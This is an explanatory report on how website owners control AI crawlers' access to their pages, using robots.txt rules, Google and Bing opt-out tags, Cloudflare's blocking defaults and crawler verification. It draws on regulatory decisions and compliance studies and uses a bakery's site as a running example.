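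The control does not affect training. For that, Google refers owners back to Google-Extended, which it now says limits the training of the models behind its AI search features. This appears to close the gap that Collins described in court. Google told the CMA that it could keep content withheld through Google-Extended out of fine-tuning, which is the further training of an already trained model for a particular task.

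However, Google's assurance covered models that it uses exclusively to generate AI answers in search, while the CMA's requirement covers the models that generate those answers, without the word "exclusively". If Google used one model both to rank pages and to write answers, it might be unclear whether the assurance went as far as the requirement.

An owner who wants to make separate decisions about Google's uses now has to combine several controls:

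| Google's use of a page | How to refuse it | What else the refusal affects |
|---|---|---|
| Crawling for Search | Disallow Googlebot in robots.txt | The page loses most of its visibility in Search, including AI features |
| Listing in search results | "noindex" tag in the page | The page disappears from Search |
| Extracts in results and AI answers | "nosnippet" tag in the page | The ordinary link has no extract |
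| Grounding AI Overviews and AI Mode | Exclude the site in Search Console | The site gets no links or visits from those features |
| Grounding the Gemini app and Vertex AI | Disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt | The same rule refuses training |
| Training Gemini models, including those behind AI search features | Disallow Google-Extended in robots.txt | The same rule refuses grounding in Gemini and Vertex AI |
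| Helping Search to understand language | No separate control | |

Anyone reading the bakery's robots.txt file can see its rules for Googlebot and Google-Extended but not its choice in Search Console, which Google stores with the owner's account. A site whose file allows both might still have refused AI Overviews. Other companies' crawlers have no access to that choice either.

#### Whether owners will use it

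An owner cannot tell from the evidence on clicks how many visitors a refusal would bring back. If the bakery excludes its site, Google can still write an AI Overview about vinegary sourdough from other baking sites, and searchers will still see it. Google warns on its help page that the content from those sites "may appear similar to yours". The bakery would lose any visits from links in the summary and might gain hardly any from the ordinary results. If most baking sites refused together, the summaries might get worse or disappear, but no single site can cause that.

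Some publishers told the CMA that AI Overviews are so prominent that a publisher may feel unable to opt out of them, and that the CMA should therefore move faster on fair payment. The CMA expects the new controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google, and has promised to consider further measures if they don't. Large news organisations may well benefit, since Google might pay to keep some of them, but it seems unlikely to negotiate with the bakery.

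### Google's case for keeping search and AI together

Google has long argued that it can't cleanly separate AI from search. The Justice Department had asked Mehta to require an opt-out for each AI model and each AI product. Liz Reid, Google's head of search, testified in May 2025 that this would not work, because several AI features on one results page share a model. She said that letting sites refuse one feature and accept another would require a separate model for every feature, which would be expensive and slow.

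This is a reasonable objection to separate choices about training, because Google cannot remove a page's influence on a shared model when the model writes an AI Overview and restore it when the same model works in AI Mode. The objection is weaker against a choice about grounding. Google can respect that choice without changing the model, by leaving the page out of the material it retrieves for an answer.

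In January 2026, when the CMA began to consult on its requirement, Google wrote in *Our approach to website controls for Search AI features* that new controls must "avoid breaking Search" or confusing its users. In February a senior executive called an opt-out that did not affect ordinary rankings "a huge engineering project". Google began testing one less than four months later. The result shows that a site can stay in ordinary search without supplying content for AI answers, though the work may have been as difficult as the executive suggested.

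Google also told the CMA that Search is an integrated product and that AI Overviews and AI Mode are becoming a single experience. It warned that letting publishers refuse fine-tuning might hurt them, because the same models are also used to help judge how relevant a page is to a search. Several publishers replied that Google already used separate systems to rank pages and write answers. The CMA thought the risk to ranking was manageable and included fine-tuning in the requirement. It sided with Google in not requiring separate controls for AI Overviews and AI Mode, since too many settings could make it harder for publishers to choose.

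Outside search, Google opposed splitting Google-Extended into one control for training and another for grounding. It argued that publishers would be "free-riding" if they accepted the visits that grounding brings but refused the training that makes the product possible. OpenAI's separate tokens already let publishers do this. In return for the visits, a site that permits grounding gives the operator current information to use in its answers. The CMA still left Google-Extended as a single control because it saw no evidence that its own concerns required a split.

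#### Separate crawlers

Some publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use separate crawlers for search and AI. The bakery could then have refused the AI crawler with an ordinary robots.txt rule and checked its server log for visits from that crawler. Google called the idea an extreme remedy that would disrupt Search. Publishers answered that Google already runs several crawlers and that one more would hardly affect their servers.

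The CMA decided that better controls would achieve the same aim at a lower cost. It cited figures from May 2025 in which Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling, Google's image crawler for 3.3%, and its other crawlers for 4.3%. Those smaller crawlers did not show that Google could cheaply run a second one across the whole web. Small extra costs for each site would also add up across Google's index.

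Even with a second crawler, Google could still have passed pages from the search crawler to its AI teams. Either way, the site owner depends on Google to keep the uses separate and on the CMA to check that it does.

### Bing's NoArchive tag

At Google, an old permission came to cover new uses. At Microsoft's search engine, Bing, an old refusal changed its meaning. The refusal was the NoArchive tag, which an owner puts in a page's code:

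```
<meta name="robots" content="noarchive">
```

Site owners originally used the noarchive tag to ask search engines not to show the public a stored copy of a page. Blake Field left this tag out of his pages. Newspapers with paying subscribers had a good reason to include it, because a cached copy let anyone read a subscribers' article for free (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining noarchive*).

On 22 September 2023 Microsoft extended the NoArchive tag to AI uses. Fabrice Canel of Bing announced that Bing would not link to pages with the tag in its chatbot, Bing Chat (now Copilot), or use them to train Microsoft's AI models, but would keep them in ordinary search results. If a page carried a second tag, NoCache, Microsoft could use only its address, title and snippet in the chatbot and in training. Bing treats a page with both tags as NoCache, the looser of the two, so an owner who added NoCache to a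 NoArchive page for extra protection got less.

A newspaper that had used NoArchive since 2005 to protect its subscriptions thus opted out of Microsoft's AI training in 2023 without doing anything. It would probably have approved of this, since a publisher that objects to a free copy is likely to object to a chatbot that retells the article. But another owner might have used the tag only to keep out-of-date prices from showing in cached copies, and been glad to appear in Bing Chat. That owner would have had to learn of the tag's new meaning and remove it.

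The NoArchive tag then lost its first purpose when Google removed its "Cached" links in early 2024 and Bing removed its own that December. Google now ignores the tag, so it restricts Microsoft's AI but has no effect on Google's.

This history also makes it harder to infer permission from a missing tag, as the Nevada court did in Field's case. Taken literally, that reasoning would mean that a page without NoArchive permitted Bing to show a cached copy in August 2023 and also to train AI models by October, though its owner had changed nothing. The court's emphasis on what Field knew offers some protection against this result. In 2007, a Brussels court had rejected this kind of inference in a case about Belgian newspapers in Google's cache. It held that copyright requires permission in advance, so the newspapers had not consented by omitting robots.txt rules or NoArchive tags.

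Microsoft is now replacing the NoArchive tag with three settings, which it announced on 30 October 2026 and which Schwartz (2026) describes in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. One covers training and another covers grounding. The third allows grounding in Microsoft's own AI products but not in the grounding services it offers to other companies. A newspaper will be able to refuse training and still let Copilot cite its articles, which NoArchive did not allow. None of the settings affects ordinary Bing rankings.

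Owners who rely on NoArchive and NoCache to opt out of Microsoft's AI have to act to keep their refusals, because the tags will stop working for this purpose on 1 March 2027, according to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026). Microsoft will start to follow the new preferences on 1 February, as it crawls each page, which leaves four weeks for the changeover. From 15 December 2026, eligible sites with the old tags can also use Bing Webmaster Tools, Microsoft's counterpart to Search Console, to set a temporary preference about grounding, which will expire on 30 September 2027. For training, owners can use the signal that four AI companies announced in October, though Cooper notes that it has no equivalent for search or grounding.

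If an owner misses these dates, the old tag will stay in the page, but Microsoft will no longer read it as a refusal of AI. This applies even to owners who added the tag in 2023 because Microsoft had said it would keep their pages out of AI training.

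## Refusing every crawler that is not named

An owner who refuses AI uses one by one has to keep up with new crawlers, new tokens and old tags that stop working. A default-deny configuration instead refuses every crawler except those the owner has expressly allowed, so the owner needs to know only which crawlers to allow.

### A default-deny file

Suppose the bakery wants to appear in Google, Bing and ChatGPT's search answers, and wants no other crawler on its website. Its wholesale prices are still in /private/. The owner writes:

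```
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: Bingbot
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Disallow: /private/

User-agent: Applebot
User-agent: Amzn-SearchBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Disallow: /
```

The first group lets three search crawlers fetch everything except the price list. The last group refuses every crawler the file does not name. The middle group is needed because without it, Applebot and Amzn-SearchBot could follow the rules meant for Googlebot.

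The first group names Googlebot and has no rule matching the sourdough page, so Googlebot may fetch the page. GPTBot is not named, so it falls under the wildcard group and must stay out. If a start-up launches a crawler called NovaBot next month, the wildcard group will apply to it too, even though the bakery's owner has never heard of it.

The table compares this file with one that refuses only GPTBot and ClaudeBot.

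| Crawler | Default-deny file | File that refuses GPTBot and ClaudeBot |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | May fetch | May fetch |
| GPTBot | Must not fetch | Must not fetch |
| NovaBot, launched next month | Must not fetch | May fetch |
| Googlebot, after Google gives it a new use | May fetch | May fetch |

The two files differ only in how they treat new crawlers. In the earlier notation, the wildcard group sets R(k, p) to "disallow" for every token k that doesn't exist yet. This addresses the New York court's concern in *Meltwater* that no site could keep an accurate list of unwelcome crawlers.

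Default-deny has no effect on U(k, t), the uses an operator assigns to a crawler the owner has allowed. If the bakery had written a default-deny file in 2010 with an exception for Googlebot, Google could still have used the sourdough page in AI Overviews in 2024. The crawlers that owners most want to allow often have several uses. According to Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, crawlers that mix search, training and fetching for users made up more than 36% of activity from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify.

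A default-deny file can help if the operator creates a separate token for the new use. When Apple introduced Applebot-Extended in 2024, a site that allowed Applebot and refused everyone else had not named the new token, so under strict RFC 9309 matching its wildcard group refused that token from the first day. But some software matches names more loosely. The parser that Mehri and colleagues used applies a group for Applebot to Applebot-Extended too, unless another group names the longer token. An owner has to name both tokens to be certain how each is treated.

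A wildcard refusal also depends on crawlers obeying it. In *Somesite I Used To Crawl*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2025) set up two websites, one disallowing everything under the wildcard and the other refusing each AI crawler by name. Nine AI crawlers visited uninvited over six months. Seven, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and CCBot, obeyed robots.txt. ByteDance's Bytespider read the file but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without reading it. Another experiment, which Mehri and colleagues cite, found that crawlers comply less often with stricter rules, and a default-deny file is about as strict as robots.txt can be.

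### How the two kinds of file age

If nobody updates a list of refused crawlers, it allows more crawlers every year, because new ones are not on it. A default-deny file, which refuses every crawler it does not name, stays equally strict without updates, but it also refuses new crawlers that the owner would have welcomed.

Suppose one new crawler appears each month for a year. Nine collect training data and three belong to new search engines. If the bakery doesn't update its file, a list of refused crawlers will admit nine that the owner doesn't want, while a default-deny file will shut out three that might send customers.

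Blocking a search engine by mistake is easier to correct than admitting the nine training crawlers, because the owner can let the search engine fetch the pages later but can't recall the crawlers' copies. It is also harder to notice, because the server log doesn't show the customers who would have found the bakery through that search engine.

Even a news site with a web team can be slow to update its list of refused crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues used the Internet Archive to trace the robots.txt files of reputable news sites. In May 2024, 52.8% of the sites refused GPTBot but only 6.5% refused ClaudeBot. More of them, 11.1%, refused "anthropic-ai", which Mehri and colleagues classify as a legacy token. A year later, 42.2% refused ClaudeBot and 43.6% refused "anthropic-ai". Refusing the legacy token does no harm but gives a site owner little protection.

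Owners can react quickly when a crawler makes the news. In July 2024, a month after reports that PerplexityBot was ignoring robots.txt, 26 news sites that had allowed it to crawl part of their content changed their files to refuse it completely. A default-deny file would already have refused PerplexityBot before the reports appeared, unless it named the crawler as an exception.

### Blocking at the network

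An owner can also refuse crawlers before their requests reach the website. If the site uses Cloudflare, a request for the sourdough page goes to Cloudflare first. Cloudflare tries to identify the program that sent it, checks the owner's settings, and either supplies the page or returns an error.

A block like this can stop Bytespider, which reads robots.txt and then ignores it. But it works only on crawlers that Cloudflare recognises, and it can only act on requests. Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended send no requests, so a site owner can refuse them only through robots.txt. Liu and colleagues describe blocking as all or nothing for a crawler that serves both search and training, because the server cannot supply a page for one use and withhold it for the other.

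Anyone can read a robots.txt file, but detecting a block requires trying to visit the site. Liu and colleagues visited 10,000 popular sites with an automated browser, identifying it first as ordinary Chrome and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers. They found that 1,433 sites, or 14%, blocked the crawler names. Only 35 of these sites also had explicit rules for the two crawlers in robots.txt, so studies that count only robots.txt rules miss many refusals.

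#### Cloudflare's defaults

On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare (2025) announced that it would block AI crawlers by default, and called itself the first internet infrastructure company to do so. In practice, it began asking the owners of new domains at sign-up whether to allow AI crawlers. Their answer is far better evidence of consent than a robots.txt file they have never opened. Existing customers had been able to block AI crawlers with one click since September 2024, and more than a million had done so.

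Cloudflare's setting for blocking AI crawlers by default refused only the crawlers on a list, so it differs from default-deny. Liu and colleagues tested the one-click version on their own website, using the names of about 600 crawlers, and found that it blocked 17 AI crawlers. Cloudflare did not publish the list. A site owner who uses such a setting no longer has to maintain a list, but still depends on Cloudflare to add new crawlers.

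Cloudflare also offers something closer to true default-deny. Its tools for stopping unwanted automated traffic block any bot it has not verified. Cloudflare (2026) explained in July that to get verified, an operator must show that it represents itself honestly and does not abuse its access. Verification used to be enough to get a bot in by default, but now the site must also allow the bot's category, such as search or training. NovaBot would therefore need approval from both Cloudflare and the site owner.

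In the same post, Cloudflare announced its September 2026 defaults for pages with advertising, which would block training crawlers and agents acting for a user but allow search crawlers. Cloudflare reasoned that an owner who puts an ad on a page wants a person to see it. Search Engine Journal reported that existing free customers who had not changed their settings would move to the same defaults.

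The most contentious part of the plan concerned crawlers with more than one use. From 15 September, a site that blocked training would also have blocked Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot, because all three collect pages for both search and training. Few sites could afford that. In August, Cloudflare began to offer a setting that disallows training and writes the site's robots.txt file to match, and made it the default for sites with advertising, according to Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training*. (As the title indicates, Cloudflare treats crawlers that don't explain themselves more strictly.)

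When September came, Cloudflare dropped the planned block for sites that only wanted to refuse training. Rijo (2026), in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training*, describes the four choices owners now have about training:

- **Allow** admits every crawler unless another rule stops it.
- **Disallow AI Training** blocks crawlers that only collect training data, such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. It admits the search crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft, with a request in robots.txt not to train on the pages.
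- **Block on pages with ads** stops both kinds of crawler, but only on pages with advertising.
- **Block** stops both kinds on the whole site, which also cuts it off from Google, Apple and Microsoft search.

The second choice combines a block with a written request. The block keeps OpenAI's training crawler from receiving the sourdough page. Googlebot still receives the page, and the bakery relies on Google to respect the request afterwards. Cloudflare could technically have blocked Googlebot too, but its customers would have lost their search traffic.

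### How many sites refuse

Few websites refuse every crawler that their robots.txt file does not name. Liu and colleagues studied 40,455 websites that had stayed popular for two years, and fewer than 2% had a wildcard rule refusing all crawlers. Mehri and colleagues examined 569 start-up websites in October 2026, and only three refused any AI search crawler. A file like the bakery's would refuse Anthropic's and Perplexity's search crawlers, so at most three of those sites could have had one.

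Refusing particular AI crawlers is more common, but the share depends heavily on the kind of site.

| Sites | Date | Refused at least one AI crawler in robots.txt |
|---|---|---|
| 2,551 of the most popular sites (Liu and colleagues) | October 2024 | 12–14% |
| 37,904 other popular sites (Liu and colleagues) | October 2024 | 8–10% |
| 3,179 reputable news sites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | 60.0% |
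| 493 misinformation sites (Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues) | May 2025 | 9.1% |
| 569 start-ups' sites (Mehri and colleagues) | October 2026 | 3.2%, counting only training crawlers |

The researchers used different lists of crawlers and defined refusal differently, so small differences between the rows mean little. The gap between news sites and start-ups is too large to be explained by these differences in method. It probably exists because newspapers sell their text rather than publishing it to sell something else, as software companies do.

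In 2024, Longpre and colleagues measured refusals by the amount of text they affected. They found that restrictions covered over 5% of the tokens (short pieces of text) in major training collections, and over a quarter of the tokens from the most actively maintained domains. This difference suggests that the sites most worth revisiting were much more likely to refuse. Google's court evidence from the same year showed a far higher share, half of one collection, but it covered only a single company's data.

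More recent counts cover sites rather than text. Cloudflare (2025) reported that by September 2025, more than 3.8 million domains used its managed robots.txt file to refuse AI training. A year later, Rijo reported that 17% of the sites on Cloudflare blocked AI training and fewer than 1% refused search crawlers. Both figures include sites whose owners accepted a setting that Cloudflare suggested.

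However, Liu and colleagues found that 484 popular sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith. These publishers had used the restrictions as a bargaining position. Another 79 sites explicitly allowed GPTBot, including online shops and some popular misinformation sites.

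### Who else loses access

#### Archives and researchers

The same two lines in a default-deny file refuse both a historian's crawler and an AI company's. The Internet Archive no longer follows robots.txt, so such a file may not keep it out, but a network block can. Common Crawl does follow robots.txt and has lost access to many news sites. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found that the share of reputable news sites refusing its crawler, CCBot, rose from 4.8% in September 2023 to 48.3% in May 2025. Most of those publishers were probably trying to keep their articles from AI companies, but they also withheld them from everyone else who uses Common Crawl's archive.

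Research on refusals depends on these archives too. Liu and colleagues took their old robots.txt files from Common Crawl, and Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues took theirs from the Internet Archive. When Liu and colleagues tested 10,000 popular sites directly, 1,487 blocked their automated browser even when it used an ordinary browser's name. The researchers could not tell whether those sites were blocking AI crawlers in particular or all automated visitors.

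A site owner can make an exception for a researcher who asks. That works for a study of ten newspapers, but nobody can write to 40,000 owners and wait for them to edit their robots.txt files. Network-level bot categories may not help either. In July 2026 Cloudflare sorted bots into eleven kinds of behaviour, including price scraping and podcast feeds, but none was archiving or academic research.

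#### New search engines and small AI developers

The bakery's file allows Google and Bing because the owner has heard of them. A new search engine would have to persuade the bakery, and every other site that refuses crawlers by default, to add its name before it had any visitors to send them.

Site owners favoured well-known crawlers long before generative AI. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues cite an early study of more than 7,500 sites, which found that the crawlers of popular search engines had better access than others. A later study of 2.2 million files found that the top two search engines generally had equal access. Under the 1994 default, unknown crawlers were still allowed to start crawling, but default-deny withdraws that permission.

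Refusing every unnamed crawler may also reward dishonesty. Cloudflare argued in July 2026 that search companies with a single crawler for search and training have an unfair advantage, because sites can't refuse them without risking their search traffic, and that this pushes newcomers towards evasion. A start-up that honestly identifies its crawler as NovaBot gets no pages from a default-deny site, but may get every page if the crawler imitates a browser.

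Licensing deals have a similar effect among AI developers. OpenAI can pay a publisher to lift its restrictions, but a university group or a small company usually can't. Such developers have relied on Common Crawl, which is losing access to the same publishers.

#### The quality of what stays open

If reputable sites refuse AI crawlers and misinformation sites don't, the text that remains available gets worse. For example, a collection might contain 90 reputable websites and 10 that spread misinformation. If they refuse GPTBot at about the rates Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found in May 2025, 53% for reputable sites and 5% for misinformation sites, GPTBot is allowed to read about 42 of the reputable sites and 9 or 10 of the others. Misinformation sites then make up about 18% of the sites it is allowed to read, compared with 10% of the whole collection.

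The effect on an actual model could be much smaller. Developers filter their data, buy some of it under licence and may hold copies from before the refusals. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not examine training data. They found that server-level blocking was about equally common in the two groups, with 24.8% of reputable sites and 25.6% of misinformation sites blocking the name ClaudeBot. The gap in robots.txt files therefore overstates the difference in what crawlers can reach.

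### The site owners' reply

Site owners can answer that they never promised to supply archives and language models. They let crawlers copy their pages in exchange for visitors, but training crawlers send them few visitors and make up a growing share of the load on their servers. In June 2026, training accounted for 52% of requests from crawlers whose purpose Cloudflare could identify, up from 22% in spring 2025.

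Some publishers also argue that refusing crawlers now could keep more of the web open later. Chris Richmond, chief executive of the fact-checking site Snopes, worried in Cloudflare's 2025 announcement that falling traffic would leave most premium publishers with no choice but subscriptions. A paywall shuts out archives and new search engines as thoroughly as a block does, and it also shuts out most human readers. This argument is strongest for sites that depend on advertising and weak for the bakery, because its income comes from selling bread.

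AI developers choose what they train on, so one that can't get enough good journalism for free can license some or filter out more of the bad material. Neil Vogel, chief executive of Dotdash Meredith, said that the company could now limit access to AI partners "willing to engage in fair arrangements". Small sites have less to bargain with. Dries Buytaert, who founded the website software project Drupal, pointed out that most creators can neither detect crawlers themselves nor negotiate licences. He welcomed Cloudflare's tools as an incomplete solution.

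The best evidence for refusing by default comes from artists. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 of them, and 59% had never heard of robots.txt. When told about a mechanism for blocking AI crawlers, more than 97% wanted to use one. Yet among 293 artists whose websites ran on Squarespace, which offers a single switch for refusing AI crawlers, only 17% had turned it on. The survey and the website count covered different groups of artists, and those who answered a survey about AI may have felt more strongly about it than most. Even so, a permissive default seems to misrepresent what many artists want.

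Refusing crawlers by default would probably misrepresent the start-ups just as badly, since they want AI systems to mention their products. Cloudflare's rule about advertising is a rough way to separate sites that want AI crawlers from sites that don't, and it would miss an artist whose portfolio carries no ads. Asking each owner at sign-up is more accurate, but it doesn't reach the owners of existing sites, many of whom last thought about crawlers when they knew only of the ones search engines run.

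## What crawlers disclose and what a site can check

Robots.txt rules, server blocks and Cloudflare's bot categories all depend on knowing which crawler sent a request and why. Most of that information comes from the crawler's operator. A site can check who the operator is, but it has almost no way to check what the operator does with a page after crawling it.

### The User-Agent header

RFC 9309 recommends but does not require that the User-Agent header contain the crawler's product token and describe the crawler's purpose. Both recommendations use the word SHOULD, which in IETF documents allows exceptions for good reasons.

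Googlebot has used this header for many years:

```
Mozilla/5.0 (compatible; Googlebot/2.1; +http://www.google.com/bot.html)
```

"Mozilla/5.0" and "compatible" are left over from the 1990s, when browsers copied each other's names so that websites would send them the full version of a page. Almost every browser still sends "Mozilla/5.0", so it doesn't help identify the sender. "Googlebot" is the product token, "2.1" is a version number, and the link leads to a page where Google explains the crawler.

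The header does not include a purpose. The bakery's owner has to follow the link to look for one, and Google can rewrite the linked page without changing the header. Google did not need to change Googlebot's name in the log when it began using the crawler's copies for AI Overviews.

No part of the header proves who sent it, because anyone can write a program that sends exactly the same line, including the link to a genuine Google page. Scrapers have good reason to call themselves Googlebot, since most sites admit it. The name Bytespider is more believable because many sites refuse that crawler, which leaves a scraper little reason to use its name.

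In *Building a better Internet with responsible AI bot principles*, Cloudflare goes beyond the standard by asking operators to disclose the legal entity responsible for a bot, a contact for complaints, and whether the bot collects pages for search, training or input to an AI model. It praises OpenAI for explaining what each of its bots is for. Cloudflare also asks that each bot have a single declared purpose. Googlebot would not meet this rule because it serves both search and AI.

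In July 2026 Lee and Becker, in *Your site, your rules*, proposed that the request itself state how the operator will use the page. Their example for Cloudflare's customers adds this line:

```
Forwarded: for="openai";use="reference"
```

The value "reference" means the operator may index the page, quote extracts and link back. "Immediate" means it will store and reuse nothing, and "full" means it may summarise and reproduce the page. The scale has no value for AI training, so the owner would also need to know the bot's category. Unlike the User-Agent header, the line would let a site refuse a request because of its stated use, but the site would still rely on the sender's word.

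### Confirming who sent a request

A site can check a crawler's name against the network address the request came from. A sender can't easily fake this address, because the server would then send the page to the fake address instead of to them. Some operators publish lists of the addresses their crawlers use. If a request in GPTBot's name comes from an address on OpenAI's list, it almost certainly came from OpenAI's systems.

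Checking a request's IP address against the operator's list works only if the operator publishes a list and keeps it up to date. Liu and colleagues found published addresses for nine of the 21 AI crawlers and fetchers they examined, including GPTBot, Applebot and CCBot, but none for ClaudeBot, PerplexityBot or Bytespider. A request from outside the list may come from an impostor, or from a new machine that the operator hasn't listed yet.

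Google also supports a reverse lookup, which uses the internet's directory of names and addresses. Suppose a program calling itself Googlebot requests the sourdough page. The bakery's server can:

1. Look up the host name registered for the program's address.
2. Check that the name belongs to a domain Google uses for its crawlers, such as googlebot.com.
3. Look up that host name and check that it leads back to the same address.

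The last step is necessary because anyone who controls an address can register any name for it, including one that ends in googlebot.com, but only Google can make a googlebot.com name point to an address. If all three steps succeed, the request came from a machine that Google recognises as its own.

A crawler can also identify itself with cryptographic signatures, which don't depend on IP addresses. The IETF's Web Bot Auth group has been working on this method. The operator creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. For each request, the crawler uses the private key to sign details such as the site's host name and an expiry time, and the site checks the signature with the public key. Nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature, and the expiry time limits how long someone could reuse a stolen signature.

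A signature is especially useful when a crawler runs on rented cloud machines, whose addresses may pass from one customer to another. It proves that somebody with the private key sent the request, but not that the key's owner is reputable, since NovaBot's operator could publish a key on its first day. Until most crawlers sign their requests, an unsigned request may well come from an honest operator.

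Cloudflare's *Control starts with Transparency*, a paper for a workshop on AI and crawling, suggests making bots' identities as open as the certificates that websites use for secure connections, which are recorded in public logs that nobody can secretly alter. Cloudflare argues that this openness would give publishers confidence in how bot operators will treat their content. That seems too optimistic, because a log of identities would show who took a page but not what they did with it.

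#### Why identity does not settle use

If OAI-SearchBot requests the sourdough page from an address on OpenAI's list, with a valid signature, the bakery knows that OpenAI has the page but not whether OpenAI will use it only for search. Liu and colleagues point out that a site owner can neither verify nor enforce a company's claim that it does not train on pages its search crawler collects.

A page could also reach a training collection even if everyone keeps their promises about the crawler. OpenAI says it does not directly train on pages that ChatGPT fetches for users. But Liu and colleagues note that a company that trains on its users' conversations may train on passages from fetched pages that appear in those conversations.

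A site owner could test whether a page reaches a model's training data by putting an invented phrase on it and allowing only one crawler to fetch it. If the model later produced the phrase without searching the web, the page would probably have been in its training data. The owner still wouldn't know how it got there, because another company might have copied the page and passed it on. A negative result would prove even less, since a model usually can't repeat a phrase that appeared on only one page in its training data.

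### How often crawlers obey

A site can check whether a crawler requests pages that robots.txt disallows. In the test by Liu and colleagues, most of the AI crawlers that visited obeyed the file. In *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025) examined many more bots and asked whether compliance depends on which rule the file contains. Over 40 days in early 2025, they collected about 3.9 million requests to 36 websites run by their university, and studied 130 bots that gave recognisable names.

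The main experiment ran on one busy site, whose robots.txt file changed every two weeks. The baseline version disallowed only three small parts of the site. The second set a 30-second delay between requests, the third limited most bots to a single folder, and the last disallowed the whole site for most bots. At the university's request, the two strictest versions exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Bingbot, so the experiment can't show whether those two obey a refusal.

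For the file that set a delay, a bot's score was the share of its requests that came at least 30 seconds after the previous one. For the other two files, it was the share of its requests that the file allowed. When a file barred bots from the whole site, only requests for robots.txt itself counted as allowed.

| Bot | 30-second delay | One folder only | Complete refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazonbot | 97% | 100% | 100% |
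| ClaudeBot | 48% | 100% | 100% |
| GPTBot | 63% | 31% | 100% |
| ChatGPT-User | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| PerplexityBot | 93% | 90% | 20% |
| Applebot | 84% | 44% | 4% |
| Bytespider | 40% | 0% | 3% |

Across all categories of bots, the average score was 62% for the delay, 31% for the single folder and 26% for the complete refusal. Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules.

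The scores partly reflect how easy each rule is to satisfy by accident. A bot that requests a page once an hour keeps to a 30-second delay without reading robots.txt. Amazonbot scored 97% although Amazon's crawlers do not support the delay instruction, while ClaudeBot, whose operator says it supports the instruction, scored 48%.

Kim and colleagues also compared each bot's behaviour under each rule with its behaviour under the baseline file, which is a better test of whether the rule made a difference. Six bots improved significantly when the file asked for a delay, and 12 did when it refused them completely.

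Apple's policy of following Googlebot's rules when a file doesn't name Applebot probably explains Applebot's 4%, which would otherwise look like a serious violation. In the two strictest files, Googlebot's group kept the baseline rules, and Applebot behaved almost exactly as it had under the baseline file. Applebot also obeyed robots.txt on the sites that Liu and colleagues set up. At the university, it departed from RFC 9309 in a way that Apple had disclosed.

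The results for OpenAI's bots are harder to explain. Both made many requests outside the permitted folder and then obeyed the complete refusal perfectly. ChatGPT-User's score may also be out of date because, according to PPC Land, OpenAI dropped its promise of compliance for that bot on 9 December 2025, about nine months after the experiment.

In each of the two strictest tests, 15 of 47 bots never requested robots.txt. On three other sites, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked it at least once a week. A bot that rarely reads the file may keep following an old permission long after the 24-hour limit recommended in RFC 9309.

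All of this evidence comes from one university, and the researchers tested each file in a different two-week period, so some changes may have had causes other than the file. Still, a site that refuses ClaudeBot or GPTBot completely can reasonably expect it to stay away, but refusing Bytespider will probably have no effect.

#### Traffic under a false name

A log entry that shows GPTBot fetching a disallowed page does not prove that OpenAI broke the rule, because another crawler could have used GPTBot's name. Kim and colleagues looked for false names by checking which networks the requests came from. If at least 90% of the requests in a bot's name came from one network, they treated the rest as suspicious. Google's network, for example, accounted for 99.62% of the requests in Googlebot's name.

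The study found suspicious requests under the names of 18 bots. Googlebot's name appeared from the most networks, as one would expect of the most useful name to fake, but only 33 of its 9,103 requests were suspicious. Baiduspider, the crawler of the Chinese search engine Baidu, had the most suspicious requests, with 381 of 15,132. False names were therefore too rare to explain most of the violations in the study.

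The method can flag real crawlers and miss impostors. It flagged some requests from AhrefsBot because they came from an unusual network, but the network's name suggests it belongs to Ahrefs, the bot's operator. It would miss an impostor who rented machines on the same cloud network as the real crawler. The university filtered out some impostors before they reached its sites, so a site without such filters might see more of them.

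If the bakery's server log shows GPTBot requesting a disallowed page, the owner can compare the request's IP address with OpenAI's list. A match means OpenAI's crawler fetched the page, possibly under a copy of robots.txt saved before the rule changed. If the address isn't on the list, the visitor was probably an impostor, and the owner can block it without complaining to OpenAI.

#### Traffic without a name

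Operators can also avoid robots.txt by not naming their crawlers. PPC Land reports that Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots in 2025, after documenting crawlers that presented themselves as an ordinary browser. Perplexity disputed this, saying Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. The dispute shows that requests from unnamed crawlers are hard to attribute, even for Cloudflare.

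Compliance studies provide little information about this traffic. At the university, recognisable bots made about 42% of page visits. The rest came from people and anonymous programs, which the researchers could not fully separate. They identified some automated browsers running without a visible window, which scrapers often use, and these scored 1% for compliance under the complete refusal.

PPC Land also cites a measurement that the company TollBit published in August 2026, in which 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached disallowed addresses. This figure seems to concern programs that fetch pages for AI answers, so it probably does not measure the share of training crawlers that break the rules. Some operators say that robots.txt does not apply to programs that fetch pages for AI answers.

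### Cloudflare's three categories

Most site owners will never run a reverse lookup or check a signature. Cloudflare can do this for its customers and sort the crawlers by purpose. In July 2026 Lee and Becker described three categories that every customer could control:

- **Search** covers bots that store or index a site's content to answer questions about it later. Site owners should expect visitors or other fair compensation in return.
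- **Agent** covers programs that act for a person, usually in real time, such as ChatGPT-User or an AI model operating a browser.
- **Training** covers crawlers that collect content to train or fine-tune a model.

The Search category includes answering questions as well as listing links, so it combines search indexing with some kinds of grounding. A site that allows Search but refuses Training therefore still allows some AI answers to draw on its content.

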